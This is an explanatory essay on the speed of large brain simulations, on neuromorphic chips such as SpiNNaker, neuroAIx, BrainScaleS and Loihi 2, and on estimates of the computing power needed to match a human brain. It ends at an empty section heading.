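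| Year | Model | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Izhikevich's brain-sized network | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| 2012 | IBM's Compass | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Blue Gene/Q | 388 |
| 2013 | Random network | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | K, 82,944 processors | 2,400 |
| 2019 | Part of the human cortex | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | K, 63,504 nodes | 322 |
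| 2020 | Human-sized cerebellum | 68 billion | – | K, 82,944 nodes | 416 |
| 2023 | Digital Twin Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 118.8 |
| 2025 | Mouse cortex | almost 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | at most 32 |
| 2026 | CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | – |

The table has no real-time factor for CerebroSim. Its main computation took about 2,900 seconds, but the factor can't be calculated without knowing how much biological time the run covered. It would be about 2,900 for one second of biological time and about 29 for 100 seconds.

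The next large brain simulation could run on JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in Germany. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) projected in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that it could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as the human cortex. The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and used 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. The Jülich researchers were preparing the full-sized run in early 2026. The brain project that NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* described that summer was CytoNet, an AI model that learned to map brain tissue from images of 21 donated brains, not the full-sized simulation.

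### Comparing K with Digital Twin Brain

Digital Twin Brain had 4.6 times as many synapses as the network simulated on the K computer in 2013 and ran about 37 times faster, so it did about 170 times as much simulation per second ten years later. If progress continued at that rate, human-sized simulations would soon run faster than a living brain.

Part of the newer model's advantage comes from its longer time steps, though. K's simulation advanced 0.1 milliseconds per step and Digital Twin Brain's advanced one millisecond, so K had to take ten times as many steps. Each step took K 0.24 seconds and Digital Twin Brain 0.065, which makes the newer machine only 3.7 times faster per step. Longer steps also lose some accuracy. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022), a fuller account of the project, compared its one-millisecond steps with steps a thousand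 times shorter. With the longer steps, the voltages were off by about 5% after a second of activity, and the error tended to grow in longer runs.

The number of synapses may be overstated too. The model gives an average of 1,000 inputs to each neuron in the cortex and 100 to each in the cerebellum. That makes about 23.9 trillion connections across the whole brain, half the published total of 47.8 trillion synapses. That total probably counts two types of synapse on every connection, since the model has two types that excite a neuron and two that inhibit it. If so, Digital Twin Brain had only 2.3 times as many connections as K's network.

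Simulation speed on K depended heavily on software and wiring. The 2019 cortex model had more than twice as many synapses as the 2013 network and used about three quarters as many nodes, yet it ran 7.5 times faster. The 2013 network was wired at random, so a neuron's targets could be anywhere in the machine. Kunkel and colleagues called this a worst case for memory and communication. In the 2019 model, connections depended on distance and each node held its own patch of cortex, so most spikes had a much shorter distance to travel. Real brains have a lot of local wiring, so the network behind jpaulson's figure of 2,400 was unusually hard to simulate.

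To test how wiring affects speed, Lu and colleagues built an artificial network in which each small region of the brain connected to just two neighbours. It ran much faster than a network of the same size with realistic long-range connections. But their model was meant to have realistic wiring, so they instead tried to place neurons that exchange many signals on the same GPU. This roughly halved the traffic on the busiest route between GPUs.

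Better chips have helped as well. *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics* (2018) describes a model of the visual areas of a macaque monkey's cortex, with about 4 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took about 12 minutes on 1,024 nodes of a Jülich supercomputer. Golosio and colleagues ran the same model on 32 GPUs in 15 seconds, about 48 times faster on far less hardware.

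### What the models leave out

The K network had 6,000 synapses per neuron. Compass had about 250, and Digital Twin Brain had about 560, or half that if its total counts each connection twice. Lu and colleagues say that a human neuron can have as many as 10,000, and that they couldn't include more in their simulation because the machine's memory and network were too slow.

Nobody knows exactly how many synapses a whole brain has, so it is hard to say how complete a model is. Feng and colleagues put the number at 100 trillion, which is how many CerebroSim has. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, put it at about 1,000 trillion, and by that estimate CerebroSim has a tenth of a brain's synapses.

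The wiring isn't copied neuron by neuron from a real brain either. Digital Twin Brain started with scans of one of its researchers, Jianfeng Feng. The scans divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres across and roughly show how strongly any two cubes are connected. The program then chose the individual connections at random. CerebroSim's wiring comes from scans in much the same way. Scientists do have a neuron-by-neuron wiring diagram for the fruit fly. A simulation based on it has about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026).

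Most of these models can't learn. K's 2013 network was an exception, because the synapses between its excitatory neurons grew stronger or weaker depending on when the neurons fired. Each of these synapses took up 24 bytes, so trillions of them needed a lot of memory. In Digital Twin Brain and CerebroSim, the strengths of the synapses never change.

Leaving out learning saves a lot of memory. If a synapse never changes, the computer doesn't have to store it. It can regenerate a neuron's connections every time the neuron fires, using a random-number generator that always gives the same results from the same starting number. Feng and colleagues tested this on a small part of their model and cut its memory use to about a fifth. The method wouldn't work for a brain that learned from experience, because the computer would have to store how each synapse had changed.

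Adding detail to the neurons takes even more computing power. The macaque and mouse cortex models have almost the same number of synapses. The macaque model, which has simple neurons, ran 15 times slower than life on 32 GPUs. The mouse model, which has branching neurons, needed 145,728 nodes and still ran up to 32 times slower than life. Each node simulated fewer than 70 neurons, compared with 6 million per GPU in Digital Twin Brain. Bossard and colleagues give the example of a detailed model of the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. It needs about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes, which makes it more than 860 times slower than life.

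Wang and Aimone expect the computing required to keep rising as researchers add learning and realistic branches to the simulated neurons, perhaps well beyond what today's supercomputers can manage. They think the neurons could then take more computing than the synapses. How much of this detail an intelligent machine would need is a separate question, but a faithful copy of a brain would presumably need much of it.

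### What the slowdown means for AI

jpaulson's figure was actually too low for a whole brain at the time, because K had simulated only 1% of one. If the time had grown in proportion to the size, a full-sized network on K would have run 240,000 times slower than life, and an hour's thinking would have taken 27 years. K couldn't have done even that, because the 1% already took up about a petabyte, most of the memory available.

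A machine as large as a hundred K computers, used entirely for one simulated brain, might have kept the slowdown factor near 2,400. On LineShine, Feng and colleagues made the network and the machine 128 times larger together, and the computing time rose by only about 2%, although the processors also spent more time waiting for messages.

If simulating a brain neuron by neuron were the only way to build human-level AI, the sceptics would have had a strong case in 2013 and would still have a fairly good one. At 65 times slower than life, an hour's thinking takes nearly three days and uses 14,012 GPUs.

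But none of these networks was thinking. RIKEN said the K run was meant to test the software and the machine, not to provide new insight into the brain. Running such a network a thousand times faster would only produce the same meaningless spikes sooner.

The cerebellum model came closer to performing a function. Yamaura and colleagues gave it a task based on the reflex that makes the eyes follow a moving scene, and its neurons fired in patterns much like those in animals.

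In a more ambitious test of Digital Twin Brain, a volunteer lay in a brain scanner, looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were. The researchers adjusted the input to the model's visual area until that area's activity matched the volunteer's scan, and let the signals spread through the rest of the simulated brain. They then used a separate statistical model to predict the ratings from the simulated activity. The predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with the volunteer's real ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The result is impressive in its way but easy to misread, because the simulation's input was fitted to the scan of a person looking at the pictures, not taken from the pictures themselves.

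The people who built these models also weren't trying to make them as fast as possible. Kunkel and colleagues chose the largest network that would fit into K's memory, and they point out that this makes the simulation slower because each processor has more neurons to handle. Researchers seem to have used better hardware to simulate more neurons rather than to run faster. In 2007, IBM simulated a network the size of a rat's cortex, with 58 million neurons firing about 7 times a second, and it ran 65 times slower than life. Sixteen years later, Digital Twin Brain simulated 1,500 times as many neurons, with the same step length and almost the same firing rate, and also ran 65 times slower than life.

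Researchers can speed up a simulation by spreading the network over more processors, up to a point. CerebroSim's whole-brain model ran about 3.8 times faster on four times as many nodes. A half-brain model ran only about 5.7 times faster on eight times as many, because each node had so little work left that it spent more of its time waiting for messages.

Shrinking the network or simplifying it helps much more. Lu and colleagues' survey includes a model of a cat's cerebellum with a billion neurons that took 0.78 seconds to simulate one second, slightly faster than life. It had more than half as many neurons as the K network, which ran 2,400 times slower than life, but its time steps were ten times as long, and cerebellar neurons have far fewer synapses on average. Researchers have also simulated much smaller networks, such as models of a single square millimetre of cortex, which they use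 to compare the speed of different machines.

Scientists have good reasons to want faster simulations. Wang and Aimone point out that epilepsy affects brain activity over short periods, but many brain disorders develop over weeks or months. A simulation running 65 times slower than life would take more than five years to simulate a month.

### When a whole-brain simulation might come

In 2013, Markus Diesmann, who led the K project, predicted that exascale computers, which do a billion billion operations a second, would be able to simulate the whole brain at the level of neurons and synapses. He hoped such computers would be available within a decade. He was more or less right about the size of the network they could simulate. Digital Twin Brain simulated as many neurons as a human brain has on a machine about an eighth as powerful, and CerebroSim reached 100 trillion synapses on an exascale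 computer.

Igarashi's *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* (2025) considers a harder target, simulating a whole brain at the level of its cells. It draws on trends in supercomputers and in how quickly scientists are classifying brain cells, mapping their connections and recording their activity. It estimates that such a simulation could be feasible around 2034 for a mouse and around 2044 for a marmoset, a small monkey. A human brain would probably take longer. Models with enough neurons already exist, but the date is this late because nobody has the data to make those neurons behave like the ones in a real brain.

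Neuroscientists are more cautious still about whole brain emulation. *What are memories made of*, a survey published in 2025, asked them when they expected it to happen for three species. The median answer was 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. They were very uncertain about the human date, with a typical range from 2075 to 2200.

If the estimated date for emulating a human brain is roughly right, the first emulated person need not run slowly, because engineers will have had most of a century to build faster computers.

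## Neuromorphic chips and small circuits that run faster than life

Simulations the size of a human brain still run slower than life, but simulations of a fly's brain, or of a small piece of a mammal's, can run faster. In 2023, a cluster of reconfigurable chips simulated a square millimetre of cortex 20 times faster than life, and an analogue system has run a cut-down version of the same tissue 10,000 times faster. Engineers call such machines neuromorphic because their circuits imitate networks of spiking neurons. Nobody has reached those speeds with a network close to the size of a human cortex, mainly because sending spikes across a large machine takes so long.

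### The square millimetre that became a benchmark

In 2014, Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published a model of the cortical microcircuit, the network under one square millimetre of cortex. It has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. The neurons form four layers, each with one group that excites other neurons and one that inhibits them. *Building on models* (Plesser, Davison and colleagues, 2025) says that work on the model began in 2006, that one doctoral student essentially built it, and that it fits into fewer than 400 lines of code.

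Neuroscientists like this patch because it looks much the same in mice and humans, and in areas that handle sight, sound or touch. It also appeals to engineers because it is about the smallest network that can give each neuron most of its local synapses without connecting the neurons more densely than in a real brain. Earlier models were often smaller, and nobody could be sure how much the smaller size had changed their activity.

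A machine's speed on the benchmark only counts if its simulated neurons behave properly. Researchers check this by comparing how often the neurons fire, how irregularly, and how closely they fire together. They can't expect individual spikes to match across machines, because tiny rounding differences soon change which neurons fire when.

The circuit doesn't have to do anything useful, though. Senk and colleagues point out that giving all the synapses in a group the same strength leaves the measured statistics unchanged, and that a mathematical theory can predict the main statistics without simulating single neurons. Plesser and colleagues describe a coarser version of a similar model that tracks groups of neurons instead of each one and runs about 150 times faster. So the benchmark measures how fast a machine can simulate individual neurons, and there may be much quicker ways to get the same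 result.

### From twenty times slower to twenty times faster

When the model was new, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. The table shows some of the later results collected by Senk and colleagues, including the electricity used per synaptic event (one spike arriving at one synapse) in nanojoules, or billionths of a joule.

| Year | Machine | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event |
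|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 4,400 nJ |
| 2018 | 24 ordinary processors | 2.5 | 9,900 nJ |
| 2018 | One GPU | 1.8 | 470 nJ |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | 600 nJ |
| 2021 | One GPU | 0.7 | – |
| 2022 | 4 ordinary processors | 0.53 | 480 nJ |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 345 reconfigurable chips | 0.25 | 284 nJ |
| 2023 | One gaming GPU | 0.27 | 74 nJ |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 reconfigurable chips | 0.05 | 48 nJ |

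Neuromorphic hardware was slow at first. In 2018 the slowest system was SpiNNaker, a machine from the University of Manchester, which ran the microcircuit 20 times slower than real time. Its designers had built it to run in real time with time steps of 1 millisecond. It fell short because the microcircuit needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which meant computing ten times as many, and because its software divided the work poorly.

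*Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulation that ran ten seconds of activity in ten seconds, finishing every step on time. It used the same kind of chips that had run slower than real time a year earlier. The team used twice as many boards, let more cores share the processing of spikes, and changed the starting voltages so that fewer neurons fired at once in the first step. Soon afterwards, ordinary processors and GPUs ran faster than real time, helped by better software and newer chips.

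The reconfigurable chips in the table are field-programmable gate arrays, or FPGAs, whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time* describes the IBM machine, which ran the cortical microcircuit model four times faster than real time. It lost only a few percent of its speed when the researchers switched to more complicated neuron models. The next year neuroAIx, built at RWTH Aachen University, ran five times faster than the IBM machine. In *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs*, Lindqvist and Podobas (2024) ran the model 25% faster than real time on a single high-end FPGA, using less than 21 nanojoules per synaptic event.

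### Energy per synaptic event

Energy use fell along with running time, largely because a machine draws power for as long as it runs. One that finishes in half the time at the same power uses half the energy. The neuroAIx boards draw almost as much power when idle as when simulating.

Ten seconds of microcircuit activity contain about 2.5 million spikes. Each spike reaches nearly 3,900 synapses, for a total of about 9.6 billion synaptic events. neuroAIx uses 48 nanojoules per event, or about 46 joules per second of simulated activity. It runs 20 times faster than real time, so it draws about 930 watts.

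Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2023), in *neuroAIx-Framework*, cite an estimate of 19 to 760 femtojoules per synaptic event in the human brain, where a femtojoule is a millionth of a nanojoule. By that estimate, neuroAIx uses between 60,000 and 2.5 million times as much energy per event as a brain.

The gap hardly matters for a square millimetre of cortex. But the whole human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, enough for some 200,000 microcircuits. If the power needed grew only in proportion to the number of microcircuits, a cortex running on this hardware at 20 times biological speed would need seven million boards and about 190 megawatts, not counting the connections between microcircuits.

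### Cores, reconfigurable chips and analogue neurons

SpiNNaker consists of a great many small, slow processors. Each chip has up to 18 cores, of a type designed for low-power devices. Each core runs ordinary software that updates its own share of the neurons, so researchers can change the neuron model by changing the software. The network between the cores is more unusual. A spike travels as a tiny packet that contains little more than the identity of the neuron that fired, and routers copy the packet wherever the route branches. This suits brain simulation, because a neuron in the brain sends the same signal to thousands of others.

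neuroAIx builds the calculation into its circuits. Each board has ten units that update up to 255 neurons apiece, one neuron per clock cycle, so a full board updates all its neurons in about 1.5 microseconds. The boards form a seven-by-five grid, with a direct cable between any two in the same row or column, so a spike can reach any board in at most two hops. At each step, a board waits only for the boards it is wired to, rather than for the slowest board in the grid, so short delays even out.

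Kauth and colleagues stored every synapse in memory, even though recalculating the connections each time would be faster, because recalculating them would have ruled out simulating learning or copying the wiring of a particular brain. To check accuracy, they simulated 15 minutes of activity on neuroAIx and on a conventional computer. The numbers of spikes differed by less than 0.5%, which was less than the difference from changing the random numbers used to build the network.

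SpiNNaker and neuroAIx calculate what a neuron would do. BrainScaleS instead uses electrical circuits that behave like neurons, an approach that *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) calls "physical modeling". A capacitor stores charge and leaks it, as a neuron's membrane does, and the circuit sends out a pulse when the voltage reaches a threshold. The voltage obeys the same equation that a supercomputer solves step by step, but it changes continuously and doesn't have to be calculated.

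How fast such a circuit works depends on how quickly its capacitor fills and drains:

response time = *C* ÷ *g*

where *C* is the capacitance and *g* is the leak. A small capacitor with a large leak responds quickly. According to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), the engineers chose large currents to make their analogue circuits more precise. With the small capacitors that fit on a chip, this made the neurons run 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than living ones. They can't be slowed down enough to work with a robot or anything else that moves at ordinary speed.

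Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, ran the microcircuit this way at 10,000 times biological speed. After 53 minutes, the circuit had completed the equivalent of more than a year of biological activity and was still firing normally. The hardware is a single silicon disc 20 centimetres across, made with a manufacturing process introduced in 1999.

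However, the circuit had only 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses, a tenth of the original's neurons and less than 1% of its synapses. The researchers had to strengthen the remaining synapses to keep the network active. The smaller size makes the raw speed a little misleading. BrainScaleS ran about 500 times faster than neuroAIx but handled only about eight times as many synaptic events per second (162 billion against 19 billion). It used less than 12 nanojoules per event, which is still at least 10,000 times as much energy as a brain uses.

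Setting up an experiment also takes time. Loading a network onto the disc takes about a minute. After that, changing the settings and simulating ten seconds of brain activity takes about ten seconds, although the simulation itself runs in a millisecond. For short experiments, then, BrainScaleS is about as fast as life, and its 10,000-fold speedup only saves time in long ones.

Even so, BrainScaleS is the best evidence that hardware can work the way neurons do without being slow. Its speed doesn't drop as the network on the disc grows, because every neuron has its own circuit and they all work at once. But a bigger network needs more silicon. One disc holds 43 million synapses, so the 100 trillion or so in a human cortex would fill over two million discs. Spikes would also have to travel between discs 10,000 times faster than they travel in a brain, so a signal that takes 5 milliseconds to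 cross a living cortex would have half a microsecond to make the equivalent trip.

### The shortest possible step

Machines that simulate in steps face a limit that has nothing to do with how much arithmetic they can do. Each step depends on the last, so

highest speed relative to life = biological time per step ÷ shortest time the machine needs per step

Each step of the simulation covers 100 microseconds of the microcircuit's activity. To run 100 times faster than life, a machine has to finish each step in one microsecond, including any messages between processors. Senk and colleagues put the delay of an older supercomputer link at 5 microseconds and that of a modern one at about 0.5. If every step has to wait for one message, the older link limits the simulation to 20 times the speed of life and the modern one to about 200 times, even if the calculations take no time.

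A single GPU doesn't need a network, but the computer has to launch a small program on it for each stage of the work, and each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds. GeNN, one of the fastest GPU simulators, needs four launches per step of the microcircuit, which take at least 10 microseconds in total, so it can't run more than about ten times faster than life. The best result in the table, 0.27, is within a factor of three of that limit.

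Kauth and colleagues measured neuroAIx's speed limit by simulating ten neurons that never fired. One board took 0.76 microseconds per step. Two boards took 1.55 microseconds, because the boards had to signal each other when they had finished. On 25 boards, where these signals need two hops, a step took about 2.9 microseconds, even with no spikes.

That is why the full cluster of 35 boards ran a toy network of 77 neurons only 34 times faster than life. The complete microcircuit, with a thousand times as many neurons, still ran 20 times faster. Each step took 4.9 microseconds, and well over half of that was the same delay that the toy network had.

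Some networks can lower the limit by going several steps between messages, as the one on the K computer did, but the microcircuit can't, because some of its connections have a delay of only 0.1 milliseconds. Newer chips should also help. Halving the size of a transistor fits four times as many into the same area, and Senk and colleagues found that the speed of ordinary processors and GPUs on the benchmark has roughly followed that rule. Based on this trend, they think it will be difficult for conventional chips to reach even ten times the speed of life without better algorithms. They consider 100 times plausible for designs like SpiNNaker and neuroAIx, provided the communication between chips keeps up.

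### Making a circuit faster and making it bigger

Engineers call it strong scaling when extra hardware runs the same circuit faster, and weak scaling when adding hardware in proportion to a circuit's size lets a bigger circuit run at the same speed. The race to simulate the microcircuit faster was mostly about strong scaling, but simulating a whole cortex needs weak scaling first.

Adding hardware to a simulation of fixed size soon stops making it faster. In 2018, the simulation on ordinary processors could use up to 32 nodes but ran fastest on 12. It used the least energy on three, and going from three nodes to 12 made it less than twice as fast. On neuroAIx, extra boards can even slow a simulation down. The 77-neuron network ran 124 times faster than life on one board, compared with 34 times on all 35, because a single board doesn't have to wait for messages from others.

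Weak scaling has looked better in small tests. When Kauth and colleagues gave each board 1,929 neurons and increased the number of boards from four to about thirty, the speed stayed near 20 times that of life, though it fell slightly. They say only a larger cluster could show whether this would last, and they expect it wouldn't with their present method, because neuroAIx sends every spike to every board.

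Sending every spike to every board would not work for a whole cortex. The neurons in the microcircuit fire about three times a second on average, so a cortex of 16 billion such neurons, running 20 times faster than life, would produce about a trillion spikes every second. At 128 bits per spike, each board would have to receive about 130 trillion bits a second, over a thousand times what its connections can carry. For larger machines, Kauth and colleagues propose sending each spike only to the boards that need it and adding direct links between distant boards.

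Plesser and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that once a machine can handle the microcircuit, "larger models should follow with relative ease". In networks smaller than the microcircuit, doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the number of synapses, but above that size it only doubles them, so memory needs grow more slowly. Signals between distant patches also take longer to arrive, which gives the machine more time to deliver them. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, the paper behind the 2018 results, adds that about half of a neuron's synapses come from inside the microcircuit, so a larger model needs only moderately more synapses per neuron. Rhodes and colleagues also thought that SpiNNaker could keep running in real time as networks grew.

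The model of the macaque monkey's visual cortex is a fair test of this argument because it consists of 32 patches of one square millimetre, each adapted from the microcircuit. In 2018, one V100 GPU simulated a single microcircuit 1.8 times slower than life. Golosio and colleagues ran the macaque model on 32 V100s, one for each patch, and it ran 15 times slower than life. With perfect weak scaling and equal patches, it would have run only 1.8 times slower.

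The macaque patches have about two and a half times as many synapses on average, which might account for a factor of 4.6, and the software was different too. That still leaves the simulation running about three times slower than the size of the patches would suggest. Golosio and colleagues say that the main bottleneck in large simulations of simple neurons is sending spikes from one node to another.

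Even 32 patches are a tiny sample of a cortex. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a similar model of one hemisphere of the human cortex, with 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses. It represents every area with just one microcircuit, so it has fewer than one in 2,000 of the neurons in a real hemisphere.

*FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) lists an apparent exception to this problem, a 2018 simulator that ran networks of 20 million to 2.6 billion neurons in real time on a single FPGA. It used time steps of a full millisecond. Its connections followed a repeating pattern that it didn't have to store, so again they could not change through learning.

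### Million-core machines and fly brains

The largest SpiNNaker machine has over a million cores. The full version of its successor, SpiNNaker2, is planned to have 10 million cores on 70,000 chips, according to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024). Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues report in *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) that one chip supports more than 150,000 neurons and 1.8 billion synaptic events a second. The full machine would therefore support about 10 billion neurons, more than half as many as the human cortex has.

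That figure measures capacity, not speed. It comes from tests on one chip with one-millisecond time steps, and the first SpiNNaker had trouble with the microcircuit precisely because the microcircuit needed shorter steps. Multiplying the one-chip result by 70,000 also assumes perfect weak scaling across the chips.

In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), a small network on a single SpiNNaker2 chip took between 5 and 12 microseconds per step, at least a hundred times faster than the same network on a consumer processor or GPU. The advantage shrank when the researchers included the time spent moving data on and off the chip.

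Other teams have tested neuromorphic hardware on a real brain's wiring. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) put the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's 140,000-or-so-neuron brain onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 research chips. Real wiring is hard to fit on such chips because it is uneven and each core has very little memory. Most of the fly's neurons have a modest number of connections, but a few have around 10,000.

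In the main test, the researchers stimulated about 20 neurons that detect sugar. The chips simulated a second of the response in 0.054 seconds, about 19 times faster than real time, while Brian 2, a standard simulation program, took 4.4 seconds. But only about 0.3% of the fly's neurons fired. The researchers then made every neuron fire at random, at increasing rates.

| Average spikes per neuron per second | Brian 2, real-time factor | Loihi 2, real-time factor |
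|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (sugar test) | 4.4 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 14.0 | 5.8 |

Loihi 2 no longer ran faster than life once activity reached about 5 spikes a second, because much of its work is delivering spikes. Brian 2 slows down much less, since it spends most of its time on work it must do whether or not neurons fire. Neurons in the mammalian cortex average a few spikes a second, so on these figures a network of this size with cortex-like activity would run only slightly faster than life on Loihi 2. Lengthening the time step to 1 millisecond cut the sugar test to 0.012 seconds, 80 times faster than life, but made little difference when the network was highly active.

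Ye fit a larger fly network onto a single low-cost FPGA. The network covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. It fits partly because the system stores one short entry for each spike in transit and looks up the spike's thousands of targets only when it arrives. This cut the memory needed for spikes in transit by about 96%.

To time the simulation, Ye fed images of handwritten digits into the fly's visual neurons. Simulating 0.1 seconds of activity took 0.087 seconds on average and at most 0.093, slightly faster than real time. An all-white image made so many neurons fire that the same step took 0.108 seconds, slower than real time. A simple program trained to read the activity of 554 of the neurons identified the digit correctly 87% of the time, although the fly network itself had not been trained.

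A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as this fly, and many times more connections per neuron. Half a million of these FPGAs could hold the neurons, but they would have to exchange spikes ten thousand times for every second of activity, which a single chip never has to do.

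## Whether human-level AI needs brain-like computation

jpaulson's objection starts from the assumption that human-level AI has to compute the way a brain does. Computers are slow at copying neurons, but that matters only if there is no cheaper way to get the same abilities. Estimates of the arithmetic needed to match a brain run from about 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP/s. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number done per second.) Depending on the estimate, the same computer could think far faster than a person or hopelessly slowly. Meanwhile, AI systems that don't simulate neurons at all are doing some very hard intellectual work, though they still fail at parts of ordinary office jobs.

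### Copying a chip or running its program

One way to play an old game for the 6502, the processor in the Apple II, is to simulate the chip transistor by transistor. The chip has about 3,500 transistors and its clock ticks about a million times a second, so the simulation takes about 3.5 billion updates for every second of play.

You could also write an emulator, a program that ignores the transistors and carries out the chip's instructions. The 6502 executes roughly 300,000 instructions a second, so an emulator that needs 30 operations for each would perform 9 million operations a second. If you rewrote the game for the modern computer, using one operation per old instruction, it would need only 300,000 a second. The game is the same in all three cases, but simulating the transistors takes more than 10,000 times as many operations as running the rewritten version.

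You can't rewrite a program without knowing what it does, however, and that can be very hard to work out from the hardware. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, describes how Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated 6502 microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter every part of the chip, they found interesting patterns but no meaningful account of how it processes information.

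Whole brain emulation is appealing because it doesn't require a theory of how the brain's parts produce intelligence. It does require a complete inventory of those parts and the rules by which they affect one another, as well as a great deal of extra computing.

Machine learning avoids the problem in another way. Developers adjust a network's settings until it performs the task, and end up with software that nobody would have known how to write. jpaulson didn't count this as progress in understanding intelligence, because IBM's Watson could answer quiz questions but nobody could say how it thought. Another commenter under *The first AI probably won't be very smart* replied that racing-car engine designers may know very little about the quantum physics of metals and still build better engines than a room full of physicists would. How fast an AI runs depends on what its program does, whether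 or not anyone understands it.

### How much detail a copy needs

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation lists eleven levels of detail, from brain regions down to quantum physics. A coarser model needs less computing power but more understanding of what the parts do.

Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that the brain has what physicists call scale separation. A computer has it, so an emulator can ignore the exact currents in a circuit as long as each one clearly represents a 0 or a 1. Turbulent water lacks it because small eddies keep affecting large ones. If the brain lacked it too, emulation would be infeasible.

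They estimated the computing needed at each level with a simple formula:

FLOP/s needed = number of parts × FLOP per part per step × steps per second

A coarse model of the brain that tracks the average activity of groups of neurons has 10<sup>13</sup> connections. At 1 FLOP per connection per step and 100 steps a second, it needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. A model of every neuron's spikes has 10<sup>15</sup> connections and needs 10 FLOP per connection per step, at 1,000 steps a second. Sandberg and Bostrom put the total for this second model at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, although their figures multiply to 10<sup>19</sup>.

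The next level down adds the currents and voltages along each neuron's branches. The model divides the brain into 10<sup>15</sup> small compartments, each needing 1,000 FLOP per step, at 10,000 steps a second. The total is 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s, ten thousand times as much as the spiking model. Adding the concentrations of chemicals in the cells raises the requirement to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s, and tracking every molecule raises it to 10<sup>43</sup>.

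Most experts polled at a workshop thought emulation would need a level of detail between the spiking model and the model with cell chemistry. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need to include the states of individual proteins. Even among people who took emulation seriously, the most popular answers covered a ten-million-fold range in the computing power required.

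### How much arithmetic the brain's abilities need

Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's tasks without reproducing a particular brain. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the amount.

The method Carlsmith trusts most starts with signals between neurons. A brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. If each arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP to process, the brain needs 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. This is much lower than the figure for the spiking model, mostly because Sandberg and Bostrom counted every synapse a thousand times a second, while Carlsmith counted it only when a spike arrived.

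Another approach is to take a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, estimate how much computation that job requires, and scale up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina's image processing and arrived at about 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this kind of estimate less weight, since the retina may be quite unlike the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does.

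The brain's energy supply also suggests an upper limit on its computation. At the physical minimum of about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit, a 20-watt brain can't erase more than about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. If every FLOP's worth of processing erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider this kind of argument conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit. If he is right, simulating the currents inside neurons, at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s, takes more arithmetic than the brain could do. The extra arithmetic goes into imitating the hardware, as it does when a computer simulates the 6502's transistors.

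Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that matching it requires more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at less than 10%. These figures estimate how much computing power would be enough, and a cleverer method might need much less.

He also acknowledged that the evidence is weak. Scientists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, since 1986, but when he wrote they still had no simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Some experts trust a simple model of a neuron until somebody shows that it leaves out something important, while others assume that all the biological detail matters until somebody shows otherwise. He suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards lower estimates.

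### The same computer at different levels of detail

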